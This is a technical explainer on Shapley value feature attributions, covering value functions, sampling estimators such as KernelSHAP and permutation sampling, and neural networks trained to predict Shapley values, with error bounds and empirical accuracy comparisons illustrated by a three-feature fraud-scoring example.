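# How accurate are neural networks that predict Shapley values, and where do they fail?

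## Shapley values, sampled estimates and explainer networks

A Shapley value is a share of credit for a joint result. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when that person joins, across the groups of colleagues who might already be there. Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to predictions, treating a model's input features as the players and its output as the payoff.

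For each prediction a model makes, the method gives one number per feature. Calculating these values exactly can take too much computing, because it requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, and sixty have more than a quintillion. Most software therefore estimates the values from a random sample of subsets. Since about 2021, some systems have instead trained a neural network to output the values directly, without sampling when they explain a prediction.

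### The formula and a game with three features

Suppose a shop uses a model to score card payments for fraud. This is the explained model, the one whose predictions need explaining. It takes three yes-or-no features: the card is new to the shop (feature 1), the payment came at night (feature 2), and the delivery address is new to the shop (feature 3). One payment has a yes for all three and scores 0.6. The value function, written v, gives the model's output when only some of the features are present:

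| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In this model, a new card adds 0.3, a night-time payment adds 0.1, and having both adds another 0.2. The address makes no difference. We still have to decide how to divide the extra 0.2 between the new card and the night-time payment.

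Take a feature i and any subset S that lacks it, and let s be the number of features in S. The Shapley value of i is

φᵢ = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all such subsets. The difference in the last bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are already present. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features of S come before i. With three features it equals 1/3 when S is empty or holds both other features, and 1/6 when S holds one of them. For feature 1 this gives

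φ₁ = 1/3 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the same sum gives 0.2 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3. So the formula splits the extra 0.2 equally between the card and the hour.

The three values add up to 0.6, the full prediction minus the prediction with no features, a property called efficiency. Shapley values have three other properties: a feature that never changes the output gets zero, two features with the same effect on every subset get the same value, and the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. Shapley proved that only one division satisfies all four, and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) start from this result in *Shapley Values*. The proof takes v as given, but for a machine-learning model somebody has to choose it.

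### What it means to hide a feature

Most models cannot run with part of the input missing, so the missing values have to be replaced with something. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most important modelling choice in this kind of explanation.

The simplest filler is a fixed baseline, such as zero or the column average. It needs only one model run per subset, and the table above uses it, with "no" as the baseline answer. However, the baseline can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the baseline. A male subject's gender gets a Shapley value of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

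A marginal value function instead replaces the hidden features with values from other rows of the data and averages the model's output over many such rows. The replacement values don't depend on the visible features, so the model can receive combinations that never occur in reality. This method is also slower, because each subset requires one model run for every row in the average.

The conditional value function averages only over hidden values that fit the visible ones. This is hard to compute. In an example from Chen and colleagues, conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet would require data on many people of exactly that height. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) proposes training a surrogate model instead. Training masks a random subset of a complete input's features and adjusts the surrogate to bring its output on the masked input close to the explained model's output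 on the complete one. The squared error is smallest when the surrogate outputs the average of the explained model's outputs over all complete inputs that share the visible values, which is the conditional value. Once trained, the surrogate needs only one run per subset. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses a surrogate as its default value function, partly for this reason.

The choice of value function can change which feature ranks first. Suppose nearly every payment in the shop's data has a "no" for all three features. Filling gaps from other payments then gives almost the same table as filling them with "no", and the marginal values stay close to 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Suppose also that new cards and new addresses always occur together, while the hour is unrelated to either. Under the conditional value function, knowing that the address is new reveals that the card is new,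 so v(3) rises from 0 to 0.3, and v(2 and 3) rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The Shapley values become 0.183 for the card, 0.233 for the hour and 0.183 for the address. The hour now ranks first, and the address, which the model never uses, gets as much credit as the card. Both sets of values are exact for their own value functions.

Chen and colleagues cite a similar case with real data, in which a mortality model does not use body mass index, yet conditional Shapley values give it high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. Some researchers therefore prefer marginal values, which describe what the model computes and so help with debugging. Others prefer conditional values because they can reveal a model that relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it. The two agree in general only when the features are independent. The label "SHAP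 values" does not identify which kind is meant, because *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined them through the conditional expectation and then, to make the computation feasible, approximated it by assuming independence, which amounts to the marginal version.

An explainer trained on one value function will therefore look wrong when compared with correct values from another. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for eight definitions of the Shapley value and computed separate reference values for each. A surrogate is itself an approximation, and Chen and colleagues note that its quality is difficult to measure because the true conditional averages are unknown outside very simple synthetic cases. If an explainer and its reference values rely on the same surrogate, the explainer could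 match those values perfectly and still reproduce all the surrogate's errors.

### Estimating the values by sampling

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so it can be estimated by averaging over a few random orders, which is called permutation sampling. In the order 1, 2, 3, the card first raises the output by 0.3, the hour then raises it by another 0.3, and the address adds 0, so this order gives (0.3, 0.3, 0). The order 2, 1, 3 gives (0.5, 0.1, 0), because the card now comes second and is credited with the extra 0.2. Of the six possible orders, the three with the card before the hour give the first result and the other three give the second. The Shapley values are their average, (0.4, 0.2, 0).

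Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that one pass through an order yields a contribution for every feature and takes d + 1 evaluations of v. This takes little computation for three features, but with sixty features and a marginal value function that averages over 100 rows, one order takes 6,100 runs of the explained model.

In the game, one random order gives the card a value of either 0.3 or 0.5, so it is always off by 0.1. Averaging over many orders reduces the error because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. The variance of the average over n independent orders is 0.01/n, so the typical error is 0.1/√n, which is about 0.02 after 25 orders, 0.01 after 100 and 0.001 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. By the central limit theorem, the same square-root law holds for permutation sampling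 in general, but the constant multiplying 1/√n depends on the input. It is large when a feature's contribution varies a lot from order to order, and zero for the delivery address, for which every order gives the exact value. The same number of orders therefore gives a less accurate estimate on inputs where the features interact strongly.

Pairing each order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra computation. Orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 give (0.3, 0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.1, 0), and their average is exact. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order plus its reverse gives the exact values whenever features interact at most in pairs. When three or more features interact, some error generally remains, and sampling more orders reduces it.

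KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches the same values through regression. It looks for one number per feature such that, for every subset, the numbers of the features present add up as nearly as possible to v of that subset minus v of nothing. The numbers must satisfy efficiency. The squared misses count with weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, s) × s × (d − s) )

where s is again the size of the subset and C(d, s) is how many subsets of that size exist. Very small and very large subsets weigh most. With three features all six subsets that are neither empty nor full happen to weigh the same, so the fit is easy to check by hand. The candidate (0.3, 0.3, 0) misses by 0.2 on the hour alone and by 0.2 on hour plus address, and its squared misses sum to 0.08. The Shapley values (0.4, 0.2, 0) miss by 0.1 on four subsets, for a sum of 0.04, and no other three numbers that add up to 0.6 do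 better. The remainder does not vanish even at the best fit, because separate numbers for card and hour cannot reproduce a bonus that appears only when both are present.

Solving the regression on all subsets takes as much computation as the original formula, so KernelSHAP draws subsets at random, in proportion to their weights, and solves the regression on those alone. Small samples can produce errors that permutation sampling does not. If the only draws are the card alone and the hour alone, the fit assigns them 0.3 and 0.1, and the efficiency condition assigns the missing 0.2 to the delivery address, which the model ignores. Pairing helps here too. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proposed drawing each subset together with its complement. In the game, adding the complements of the two draws is enough to recover the Shapley values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

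Covert and Lee also ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset and found that nearly all of its error was random scatter rather than systematic bias. They conjectured that the scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of subsets, and Mayer and Wüthrich later proved it. When Mayer and Wüthrich checked this on a four-feature game, with 1,000 repetitions at each sample size from 256 to 65,536 subsets, the scatter closely followed the predicted curve. Whether KernelSHAP or sampling orders is better seems to depend on whether one compares them per sample or per evaluation. In a ten-feature game, a pair of orders gave a more precise estimate than a pair of subsets, but by the authors' count it took 20 evaluations rather than 2, and KernelSHAP was more precise per evaluation.

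Exact Shapley values are available only for small games and a few special types of model. For everything else, researchers judge explainers against reference values, which are sampled estimates run long enough to stand in for the exact ones. These reference values still have sampling error, so the comparison cannot resolve differences smaller than that error.

### Networks that predict the values

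Sampling starts from scratch for every payment, even if it is nearly identical to the last. An amortized explainer is a network that takes the input and outputs all d Shapley values in one forward pass. It is called amortized because the computation used for training is spread over every later explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say sampling is too slow for risk systems that must respond within milliseconds. Amortized explainers are also used on data other than customer tables. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies them to networks that solve differential equations, where one trained explainer works for every grid resolution, while sampling methods have to run again for each. *GRAIL* (2026) applies them to time series such as heart recordings.

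Training such a network on exact Shapley values would require the computation it is supposed to avoid, so researchers use one of two substitutes. FastSHAP (Jethani and colleagues) turns the KernelSHAP regression into a training loss that needs no Shapley values. Each step draws an input and a random subset of its features, adds up the network's values for the features in the subset, compares the sum with v of the subset minus v of the empty set, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. The other substitute is ordinary regression onto sampled estimates, which are noisy but take little compute. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach in detail. In the three-feature game, a training label from one random order is (0.3, 0.3, 0) half the time and (0.5, 0.1, 0) the other half, and the output with the smallest average squared error is their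 mean, (0.4, 0.2, 0). Random noise in the labels only slows training, but systematic bias makes the network learn the wrong function. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows that both approaches solve the same fitting problem but measure distance from the Shapley values differently.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, training would ideally produce an explainer that outputs the exact Shapley values. Real training falls short of this and leaves some error. A user can reduce the error in a sampled estimate by drawing more samples, and can estimate its size from the scatter among them, but rerunning a trained explainer only gives the same answer. Chen and colleagues note that separate training runs produce different estimates, but a user normally has only one trained explainer.

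Suppose the shop's explainer outputs 0.2 for the card and 0.4 for the hour, the reverse of the correct values. The total is still 0.6, so an efficiency check would not detect the error, and an analyst would conclude that the time of the payment mattered most. Long sampling runs can establish the average size of such errors, but the average doesn't show whether they are concentrated in a few strange payments, which may be the ones that most need explaining. The analyst has only the explainer's output, and checking it requires the sampling that the explainer was meant to replace. Whether an explainer saves computation depends on how many explanations it produces, because training and these checks also take computation.

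## What theory guarantees about the error

Jethani and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible FastSHAP loss outputs exact Shapley values. The loss averages the KernelSHAP regression objective over inputs, and the only solution to each input's regression is that input's Shapley values. A network that solves every regression therefore has the lowest possible loss.

A trained network outputs exact Shapley values only if several conditions hold. Training must draw inputs from the whole distribution, or from a dataset large enough to represent it. The optimiser must find the global minimum of the loss, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. The network must also be able to represent the function that maps each input to its Shapley values. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but this function may not be continuous. If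 the shop's fraud model were a decision tree with a fixed baseline, its score and the Shapley values would jump when the payment amount crossed a threshold. A neural surrogate avoids this problem because its output changes continuously with the input. Jethani and colleagues explained boosted trees on two of their four tabular datasets, but by default they did so through neural surrogates.

Even then, the result holds only "almost surely" under the training distribution, meaning everywhere except on a set of inputs with probability zero. A kind of payment that the distribution never produces doesn't affect the loss, so a perfectly trained explainer could output anything for it.

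If the value function is a surrogate, its errors also carry over into the Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) bounds this effect for a learned value function that is off by at most ε on every subset. A feature's contribution to a subset is the difference between two outputs, so it is off by at most 2ε. The Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it is also off by at most 2ε. Two features' Shapley values can be off by 2ε in opposite directions, so their order is certain only if the values differ by more than 4ε. In the three-feature game, the card's Shapley value is 0.2 higher than the hour's, so any surrogate with errors below 0.05 on every subset would keep the card first. However, ε is usually unknown, for the same reason that the true conditional averages are unknown.

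### Making the total right

The remaining condition is efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the prediction. Without it, the Shapley values no longer minimize the loss. In the three-feature game, the numbers that best fit the six subsets without this constraint are 0.36 for the card, 0.16 for the hour and −0.04 for the address. Their squared errors sum to 0.016, compared with 0.04 for the Shapley values, so perfect training would produce these numbers instead. They add up to 0.48, although the prediction is 0.6.

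Jethani and colleagues correct this by splitting the gap equally among the features. Here the gap is 0.12, and adding 0.04 to each number gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the exact Shapley values. This recovers them exactly because the regression weights treat all features alike, so leaving the total unconstrained shifts every number by the same amount.

An imperfect explainer has other errors too, and the correction removes only some of them. Suppose the network outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0.05). The sum is 0.75, which is 0.15 too high, so the correction subtracts 0.05 from each number and gives (0.45, 0.15, 0). The total error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors, falls from 0.112 to 0.071. The card and the address improve, but the hour, which was exactly right, is now 0.05 too low.

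Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases the total error. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error is the sum of a part that all features share and a remainder, and the correction removes the shared part. In the example, 0.0125 = 0.0075 + 0.005, and the correction removes the 0.0075. The guarantee does not hold for the error of a single feature. The correction also adds the same amount to every feature's value, so it cannot change their ranking. If an explainer swaps the values of card and hour, the total is already right, so the correction changes nothing.

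The correction's benefit varies in practice. On census data with 12 features, the average distance from the reference values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when Jethani and colleagues applied it only to the finished network, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. On bankruptcy data with 96 features, correcting only the finished network barely changed the distance (0.0408 against 0.0407), but also correcting during training reduced it to 0.030. Training with a loss that also penalized the gap made the results slightly worse on both datasets, with or without the correction.

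### From training loss to error

In practice, training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) derives a bound on the remaining error. The paper explains image classifiers that split each image into 196 patches and treat each patch as a feature.

For one input, let eᵢ be the explainer's output for feature i minus that feature's Shapley value. If the explainer satisfies efficiency, these errors sum to zero. The loss for this input is the average squared difference between the sum of the outputs for the features in a random subset S and the value of S relative to the empty set, with S drawn using the KernelSHAP weights. Replacing the Shapley values with the explainer's outputs changes the sum for S by e(S), the total error of the features in S. The Shapley values minimise the loss among outputs with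 the same total, so the terms linear in the errors cancel, and the loss rises by exactly the average of e(S)².

Let p₁ be the probability that S contains a given feature, and p₂ the probability that it contains two given features. Then the average of e(S)² is

p₁ Σ eᵢ² + p₂ Σ eᵢeⱼ

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. Since the errors sum to zero, that second sum equals −Σ eᵢ², and the whole expression becomes (p₁ − p₂) Σ eᵢ². For the KernelSHAP weights, p₁ − p₂ works out at 1/(2H(d − 1)), where H(d − 1) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(d − 1). So, for each input,

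squared error = 2H(d − 1) × (loss − loss of the exact Shapley values)

The three-feature game confirms this. The squared misses of the candidate (0.3, 0.3, 0) sum to 0.08, an average of 0.0133 per subset, compared with 0.0067 for the Shapley values. The difference is 0.0067 and H(2) is 1.5, so the formula gives 2 × 1.5 × 0.0067 = 0.02. The candidate is off by 0.1 on two features, so its squared error is also 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

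Covert, Kim and Lee derive this step as an inequality from a general property of convex functions. It is actually an equality, because the regression objective curves equally in every direction that leaves the total unchanged. Musco and Witter (2024) proved this as a lemma, for a different purpose, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*.

Averaging over inputs turns the two losses into L, the explainer's loss, and L*, the loss that exact Shapley values would have. A mean is never larger than the square root of the mean of the squares, so

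mean error ≤ √( 2H(d − 1) × (L − L*) )

For 196 patches, H(195) is about 5.85, so an excess loss of 0.001 allows a mean error of about 0.108. This is the combined error over all patches. Spread evenly, it comes to 0.0077 per patch, which is more than the average patch's Shapley value if the model's output is a probability. In that case, the 196 values sum to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.0051.

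The same excess loss would allow a mean error of only 0.055 with three features. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert and colleagues point out that the FastSHAP loss might therefore become less effective as the number of features grows. But the harmonic number grows slowly, roughly as the logarithm of d. In the paper's comparison at 196 patches, FastSHAP and regression onto sampled labels had similar errors at each computing budget.

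Using the bound requires knowing L*, which is usually unknown and isn't zero when features interact. In the three-feature game, the exact Shapley values have a loss of 0.0067, but calculating it requires those values or the outputs for all subsets. Without knowing L*, one can't tell whether a training loss that levels off at 0.0077 comes from a nearly perfect explainer or a poor one. Setting L* to zero keeps the bound valid but makes it very loose. In the game, a perfect explainer would get an upper limit of 0.14 on an error that is actually zero. Estimating L* properly requires accurate Shapley values for a sample of inputs, which could be used to measure the explainer's error directly.

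Covert, Kim and Lee call the bound unappealing as an evaluation metric. They recommend comparing explainers by their loss instead, which works because L* is the same for every explainer of the same model on the same inputs and so cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. They tested six explainer designs on a set of photographs, and the test losses ranged from 4.318 to 4.351. The design with the lowest loss fine-tuned an entire pretrained network and added an attention layer. Unless chance in the choice of test subsets affected the ranking, this design also had the smallest mean squared error of the six, but we can't tell from the losses whether that error was small.

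### Noisy labels and biased labels

Explainers trained by regression onto sampled estimates need a different analysis, because their labels are wrong to begin with. *Stochastic Amortization* divides the average squared error of the labels into two parts. The noise N is how much repeated estimates for the same input scatter around their own average. The bias B is the squared distance from that average to the exact Shapley values. If M is the explainer's mean squared distance from its labels and E its mean squared distance from the exact values, then

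( √(M − N) − √B )² ≤ E ≤ ( √(M − N) + √B )²

With unbiased labels, B is zero and E equals M − N, so an explainer that gets closer to the labels on average also gets closer to the Shapley values by the same amount. With biased labels, an explainer that reaches the lowest possible M still has an error of B, which more labels of the same kind will not reduce.

In the three-feature game, labels from one random order have no bias, but their noise is 0.02, so even a perfect explainer can't get its training loss below 0.02. If a programming error makes every label use the order 1, 2, 3, all labels are (0.3, 0.3, 0) and the noise is zero. Training can then bring the loss down to zero, lower than the perfect explainer's loss, even though the explainer has learned the wrong values and has a squared error of 0.02.

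Noisy labels can still slow training. For a linear explainer trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the excess loss that grows with the noise and shrinks in proportion to the number of training steps. They expect neural networks to behave similarly, although the proof does not cover them, and they note that very high noise could make training fail. The equality E = M − N applies to averages over fresh inputs and labels. In their experiments, each training image had one noisy label, which a large network could memorise, so they decided when to stop training by checking the explainer against independently sampled labels on other images.

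Covert and colleagues tested the effect of bias on an image classifier with 196 patches, using labels from KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and SGD-Shapley. KernelSHAP has a small bias that shrinks as the number of subsets grows, and permutation sampling has none. SGD-Shapley has a known bias, and it approaches the solution of the KernelSHAP regression in small gradient steps instead of solving it outright. They tuned SGD-Shapley in several ways, and its labels often had the lowest squared error of the three. For reference values, they ran KernelSHAP with a million samples on each of 100 images.

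The explainers trained on KernelSHAP and permutation labels were more accurate than their labels. The explainer trained on SGD-Shapley labels was worse than its labels on all four measures: squared error, two kinds of correlation with the reference values, and how often the sign was right. The SGD-Shapley labels were the most accurate, so choosing an estimator by label accuracy would have produced the worst explainer.

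Covert and colleagues attribute the result to bias, and the direction of the result fits their theory. But bias alone cannot explain why the explainer did worse than its labels. The squared error of the labels is B + N, and an explainer that learned their average perfectly would have an error of B, which is no larger than B + N. The explainer must therefore also have failed to learn that average well. Perhaps most of the error in the SGD-Shapley labels was bias, which left little noise for training to average away, and the network then added errors of its own.

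### What the average leaves open

All these results concern averages over inputs, which can hide large errors on a few inputs. Suppose an explainer's error is 1 on 99% of inputs and 20 on the remaining 1%. Its mean error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19, only 19% higher than if the error were 1 on every input. An explainer with an error of 1.19 on every input would have the same mean.

The mean squared error is more sensitive to rare large errors. In the same example it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 400 = 4.99, a fivefold rise. The harmonic-number bound is tight only if every input has the same error. Here, even with L* known, it would allow a mean error of √4.99 ≈ 2.23, when the true mean is 1.19.

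A known mean squared error limits how common large errors can be. With 196 patches and an excess loss of 0.001, the mean squared error is 0.0117, so at most 4.7% of images (0.0117/0.5²) can have an error of 0.5 or more. This bound doesn't identify which images those are.

A lower squared error does not guarantee a more accurate ranking of image patches, as Covert and colleagues found when they trained explainers for Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley values but give every subset the same weight. Most images had very small Banzhaf values, and the few with large ones dominated the loss. The resulting explainer had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches less accurately. This can happen when an explainer fits the few large cases and outputs almost zero for the others. The problem did not appear with Shapley values, which Covert and colleagues attribute in part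 to efficiency, because it ties the values for each image to the size of the prediction.

Covert and Lee show that, for any value function with bounded outputs, KernelSHAP converges to the exact Shapley values as the number of sampled subsets grows. This guarantee applies to each input separately, however rare, and does not depend on a training distribution. They also construct an unbiased version whose variance can be estimated from the samples, which gives a margin of error for each feature and a rule for when to stop sampling. Mayer and Wüthrich note that if the features do not interact, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the sampled subsets are varied enough to determine the regression.

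These are mostly statements about long runs, but newer results also cover runs of limited length. Musco and Witter changed KernelSHAP to draw every subset size equally often and called the result Leverage SHAP. For a fixed probability of failure, it needs on the order of d log d + d/ε evaluations of v to guarantee

squared error ≤ ε × γ × (sum of the squared Shapley values)

The user chooses the tolerance ε, and γ measures how poorly a sum of one number per feature fits the game. γ is zero without interactions and grows as they become stronger. Musco and Witter found that accuracy fell as γ rose for every regression-based estimator they tried. So sampling has hard inputs too, but there the user can compensate with more evaluations. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) estimates that the square-root law describes the error well after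 on the order of d log⁴ d subsets for KernelSHAP and d log² d for Leverage SHAP. Neither result gives the constants, so they describe how the work grows with d better than they predict the number of runs needed for a given model.

Covert, Kim and Lee answer that no approximation algorithm can guarantee exact values, which is true of any finite sampling run. But a user who doubts one explanation can improve it by sampling more, whereas retraining an explainer lowers the average error and may not lower the error on that input.

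*Verified SHAP* (2026) offers a stricter check on single explanations when the explained model is a neural network. It divides the subsets that lack a feature into groups and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on what the feature adds to the subsets in each group. Averaging these limits, weighted by each group's share in the Shapley formula, gives an interval that must contain the exact Shapley value. In the three-feature game, the card adds between 0.3 and 0.5 to every subset, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. An explainer that outputs 0.2 for the card is provably wrong, even if its outputs add up to the right total. Splitting the subsets into those with and without the hour narrows the interval to the single value 0.4.

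## Direct comparisons with long sampling runs

Researchers measure an explainer's error directly by running KernelSHAP or permutation sampling on a few inputs until the estimates barely change. They then average the explainer's distance from these reference values.

Long sampling runs take so much computation that these comparisons cover few inputs. In 2021, Jethani and colleagues made such comparisons for tabular data but considered them infeasible for images. In 2022, Covert, Kim and Lee made them for 100 photographs of 196 patches each. They used a stopping rule from *Improving KernelSHAP*, ending each run once the largest standard deviation among the features fell below their chosen threshold, a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest values. Each photograph took roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations of the classifier, or 30 minutes to two hours.

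A distance of 0.03 is hard to judge on its own, so most studies also run an ordinary sampler on the same inputs and count how many model runs it needs to get equally close to the reference values. In the three-feature fraud game, an explainer whose value for the card is off by 0.02 is as accurate as a sampler using 25 random orders, and one that is off by 0.01 is as accurate as a sampler using 100. Halving the error quadruples the count, so these counts make explainers look further apart than their errors do.

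The count also depends on the explained model. If the bonus for a new card at night were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the sampler's errors would double. An explainer that is off by 0.02 would then match the sampler's accuracy with 100 orders rather than 25, even though its own error is unchanged.

### Measures that can disagree

Studies compare the explainer's outputs with the reference values in several ways. Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between them, L2 distance is the square root of that sum, and L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of values rise and fall together, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear among the k highest-ranked in both sets, and sign agreement is the share of features for which the explainer's output has the same sign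 as the reference value.

In the fraud game, the correct values are 0.4 for the card, 0.2 for the hour and 0 for the address. Suppose explainer A exaggerates the differences between them, while explainer B narrowly puts the hour ahead of the card:

| | Card | Hour | Address | Squared error | Pearson | Spearman | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 | yes |
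| Explainer B | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.84 | 0.5 | no |

B is far better by squared error and worse by every other measure in the table. Which one is better depends on the use. An analyst who looks only at the top reason for an alert is better off with A, but A also wrongly attributes a 0.3 drop in the score to the new address, which the model doesn't use. Sign agreement doesn't capture this error, because the address's true value is zero and has no sign. In photographs, many patches have values close to zero, so sign agreement partly depends on patches that hardly matter.

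Even the choice between L1 and L2 distance can affect how accurate a network appears. FastSHAP's best L2 distances were similar on the census data (0.023) and the bankruptcy data (0.030), but its L1 distance was nearly three times as large on the bankruptcy data (0.244, against 0.086 on the census data). Small errors spread over the 96 bankruptcy features add up in L1 but contribute little to L2.

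In *Stochastic Amortization*, the correlations and the squared error also weight images differently. Covert and colleagues calculated each correlation for each image separately and then took the mean, so every image counted equally. They calculated the squared error over all the values together, so images with large values counted for more.

This difference was visible when they trained explainers for two relatives of the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and LIME. The Banzhaf explainer had a lower squared error than its training labels but a worse ranking, as the theory section described. LIME is an older method that fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for random feature subsets, much as KernelSHAP does but with different weights. Its explainer also had a lower squared error than its training labels but correlated less well with the reference values.

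Covert and colleagues then rescaled every label to the same length, so that images with large values no longer dominated training. The Banzhaf explainer's correlations rose above those of its labels, but its squared error became higher than theirs. The first Banzhaf explainer had shown the opposite pattern, so which of the two looks successful depends on the measure. For LIME, rescaling modestly improved the correlations, at least when the labels were noisy. In theory, however, rescaling biases the labels, because the length comes from the noisy label itself.

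For Shapley values, explainers trained on KernelSHAP or permutation labels were more accurate than those labels by both squared error and ranking. This agreement makes the squared-error results for Shapley explainers easier to trust, but only where someone has also checked the rankings.

### Tabular data

The first large comparison was the FastSHAP paper. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on census, news and bankruptcy data, with 12, 60 and 96 features, and counted the model runs that four samplers needed to match the explainer:

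| Sampler | Model runs needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with each subset paired with its complement | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with each order paired with its reverse (antithetical sampling) | 200–500 |

The explainer needed one forward pass. These figures were impressive in 2021, but the explainer's accuracy is modest. For the 96 features of the bankruptcy data, a single order and its reverse take about 190 model runs, so antithetical sampling matched the explainer after one to three pairs of orders. That many pairs give a usable rough estimate, but generally one that is far from converged.

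The census data have only twelve features, which form 4,096 subsets. Computing exact Shapley values would therefore have taken between two and three and a half times as many runs as KernelSHAP needed to match FastSHAP. For a table this small, exact values can serve as a reference without sampling noise.

The counts also depend heavily on the sampler. The same explainer looks several times better when compared with plain KernelSHAP than with antithetical sampling. Leverage SHAP, the variant of KernelSHAP with an accuracy guarantee for runs of limited length, came out after FastSHAP and all the other explainers in this section. If it needs fewer runs than KernelSHAP for the same accuracy, as it was designed to, then all the KernelSHAP counts here overstate how well the explainers compare with a current sampler.

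By default, FastSHAP learns from a surrogate, a smooth neural network that may be easy for another network to imitate. To test whether FastSHAP does well only for this reason, Jethani and colleagues used a fourth dataset, from a bank's marketing campaign, with 17 features. They trained and tested explainers for three value functions: the surrogate, the marginal version, and a fixed baseline of column averages and most common categories. In every case the samplers needed at least 200 evaluations to match the explainer, and in some cases nearly 1,000.

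So the surrogate was not essential to the result. But the model being explained for the marketing data was a neural network, and so all three targets were fairly smooth. The test did not cover a tree model explained without a surrogate, which is harder because the tree model's Shapley values jump at thresholds.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with SimSHAP, an explainer that learns by ordinary regression onto unbiased sampled estimates. They used the same three kinds of data, tree models for all three, and neural surrogates as the value functions. Each training step used 64 subsets per input, in complementary pairs. SimSHAP's L1 and L2 distances from the converged KernelSHAP values were comparable to FastSHAP's. Zhang and colleagues report that the two methods differ mainly in how they measure distance during training, and that this difference had little effect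 in their experiments.

### Photographs

Covert, Kim and Lee's explainer for vision transformers is called ViT Shapley. Plain KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs of the classifier to match it on the 100 photographs, which came from a ten-class dataset called ImageNette. Two years later, Covert and colleagues trained explainers on noisy labels for the same dataset, with the same transformer size and number of patches. These explainers were only as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 samples, measured against reference values from a million samples for each of 100 images.

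Much of the difference may come from the sampler. The 120,000 figure is for the original KernelSHAP. When Covert, Kim and Lee paired each subset with its complement, KernelSHAP matched ViT Shapley after about 40,000 runs, the top of the later paper's range. The later paper used the open-source code that Jethani and colleagues had used to run both the original and paired versions. If its KernelSHAP runs were paired, the two results nearly agree.

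Training could explain some of the remaining difference. In the later study, an explainer trained on labels from only 512 subsets per image had the same squared error as sampling with about 20,000 samples, and more accurate labels reduced the error further. The value functions also differed. ViT Shapley's classifier masked its attention to hidden patches, while the later study set hidden patches to zero. The number of samples needed to match an explainer depends on how noisy the sampler is for a particular model and value function, so two equally accurate explainers could get different counts.

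The choice of training loss is a less likely cause. ViT Shapley used the FastSHAP loss. Covert and colleagues found that training with this loss was about as accurate as regression at equal compute, and slightly more accurate at the largest budget. Both were much more accurate than using the same compute to run KernelSHAP on each image separately. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found on tabular data.

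The gap in error is smaller than the gap in the number of runs. If the sampler's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, tripling the runs divides the error by about 1.7, and using twelve times as many divides it by about 3.5.

Neither count means that the explanations are close to exact. ViT Shapley's outputs had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the reference values for an image's true class, and nearly 0.7 on average for the other classes. If these are linear correlations, the outputs account for a little under two thirds of the variation among patches for the true class and about half for the others. ViT Shapley can match 120,000 runs and still have errors this large because, with 196 patches, KernelSHAP itself is noticeably wrong after that many runs.

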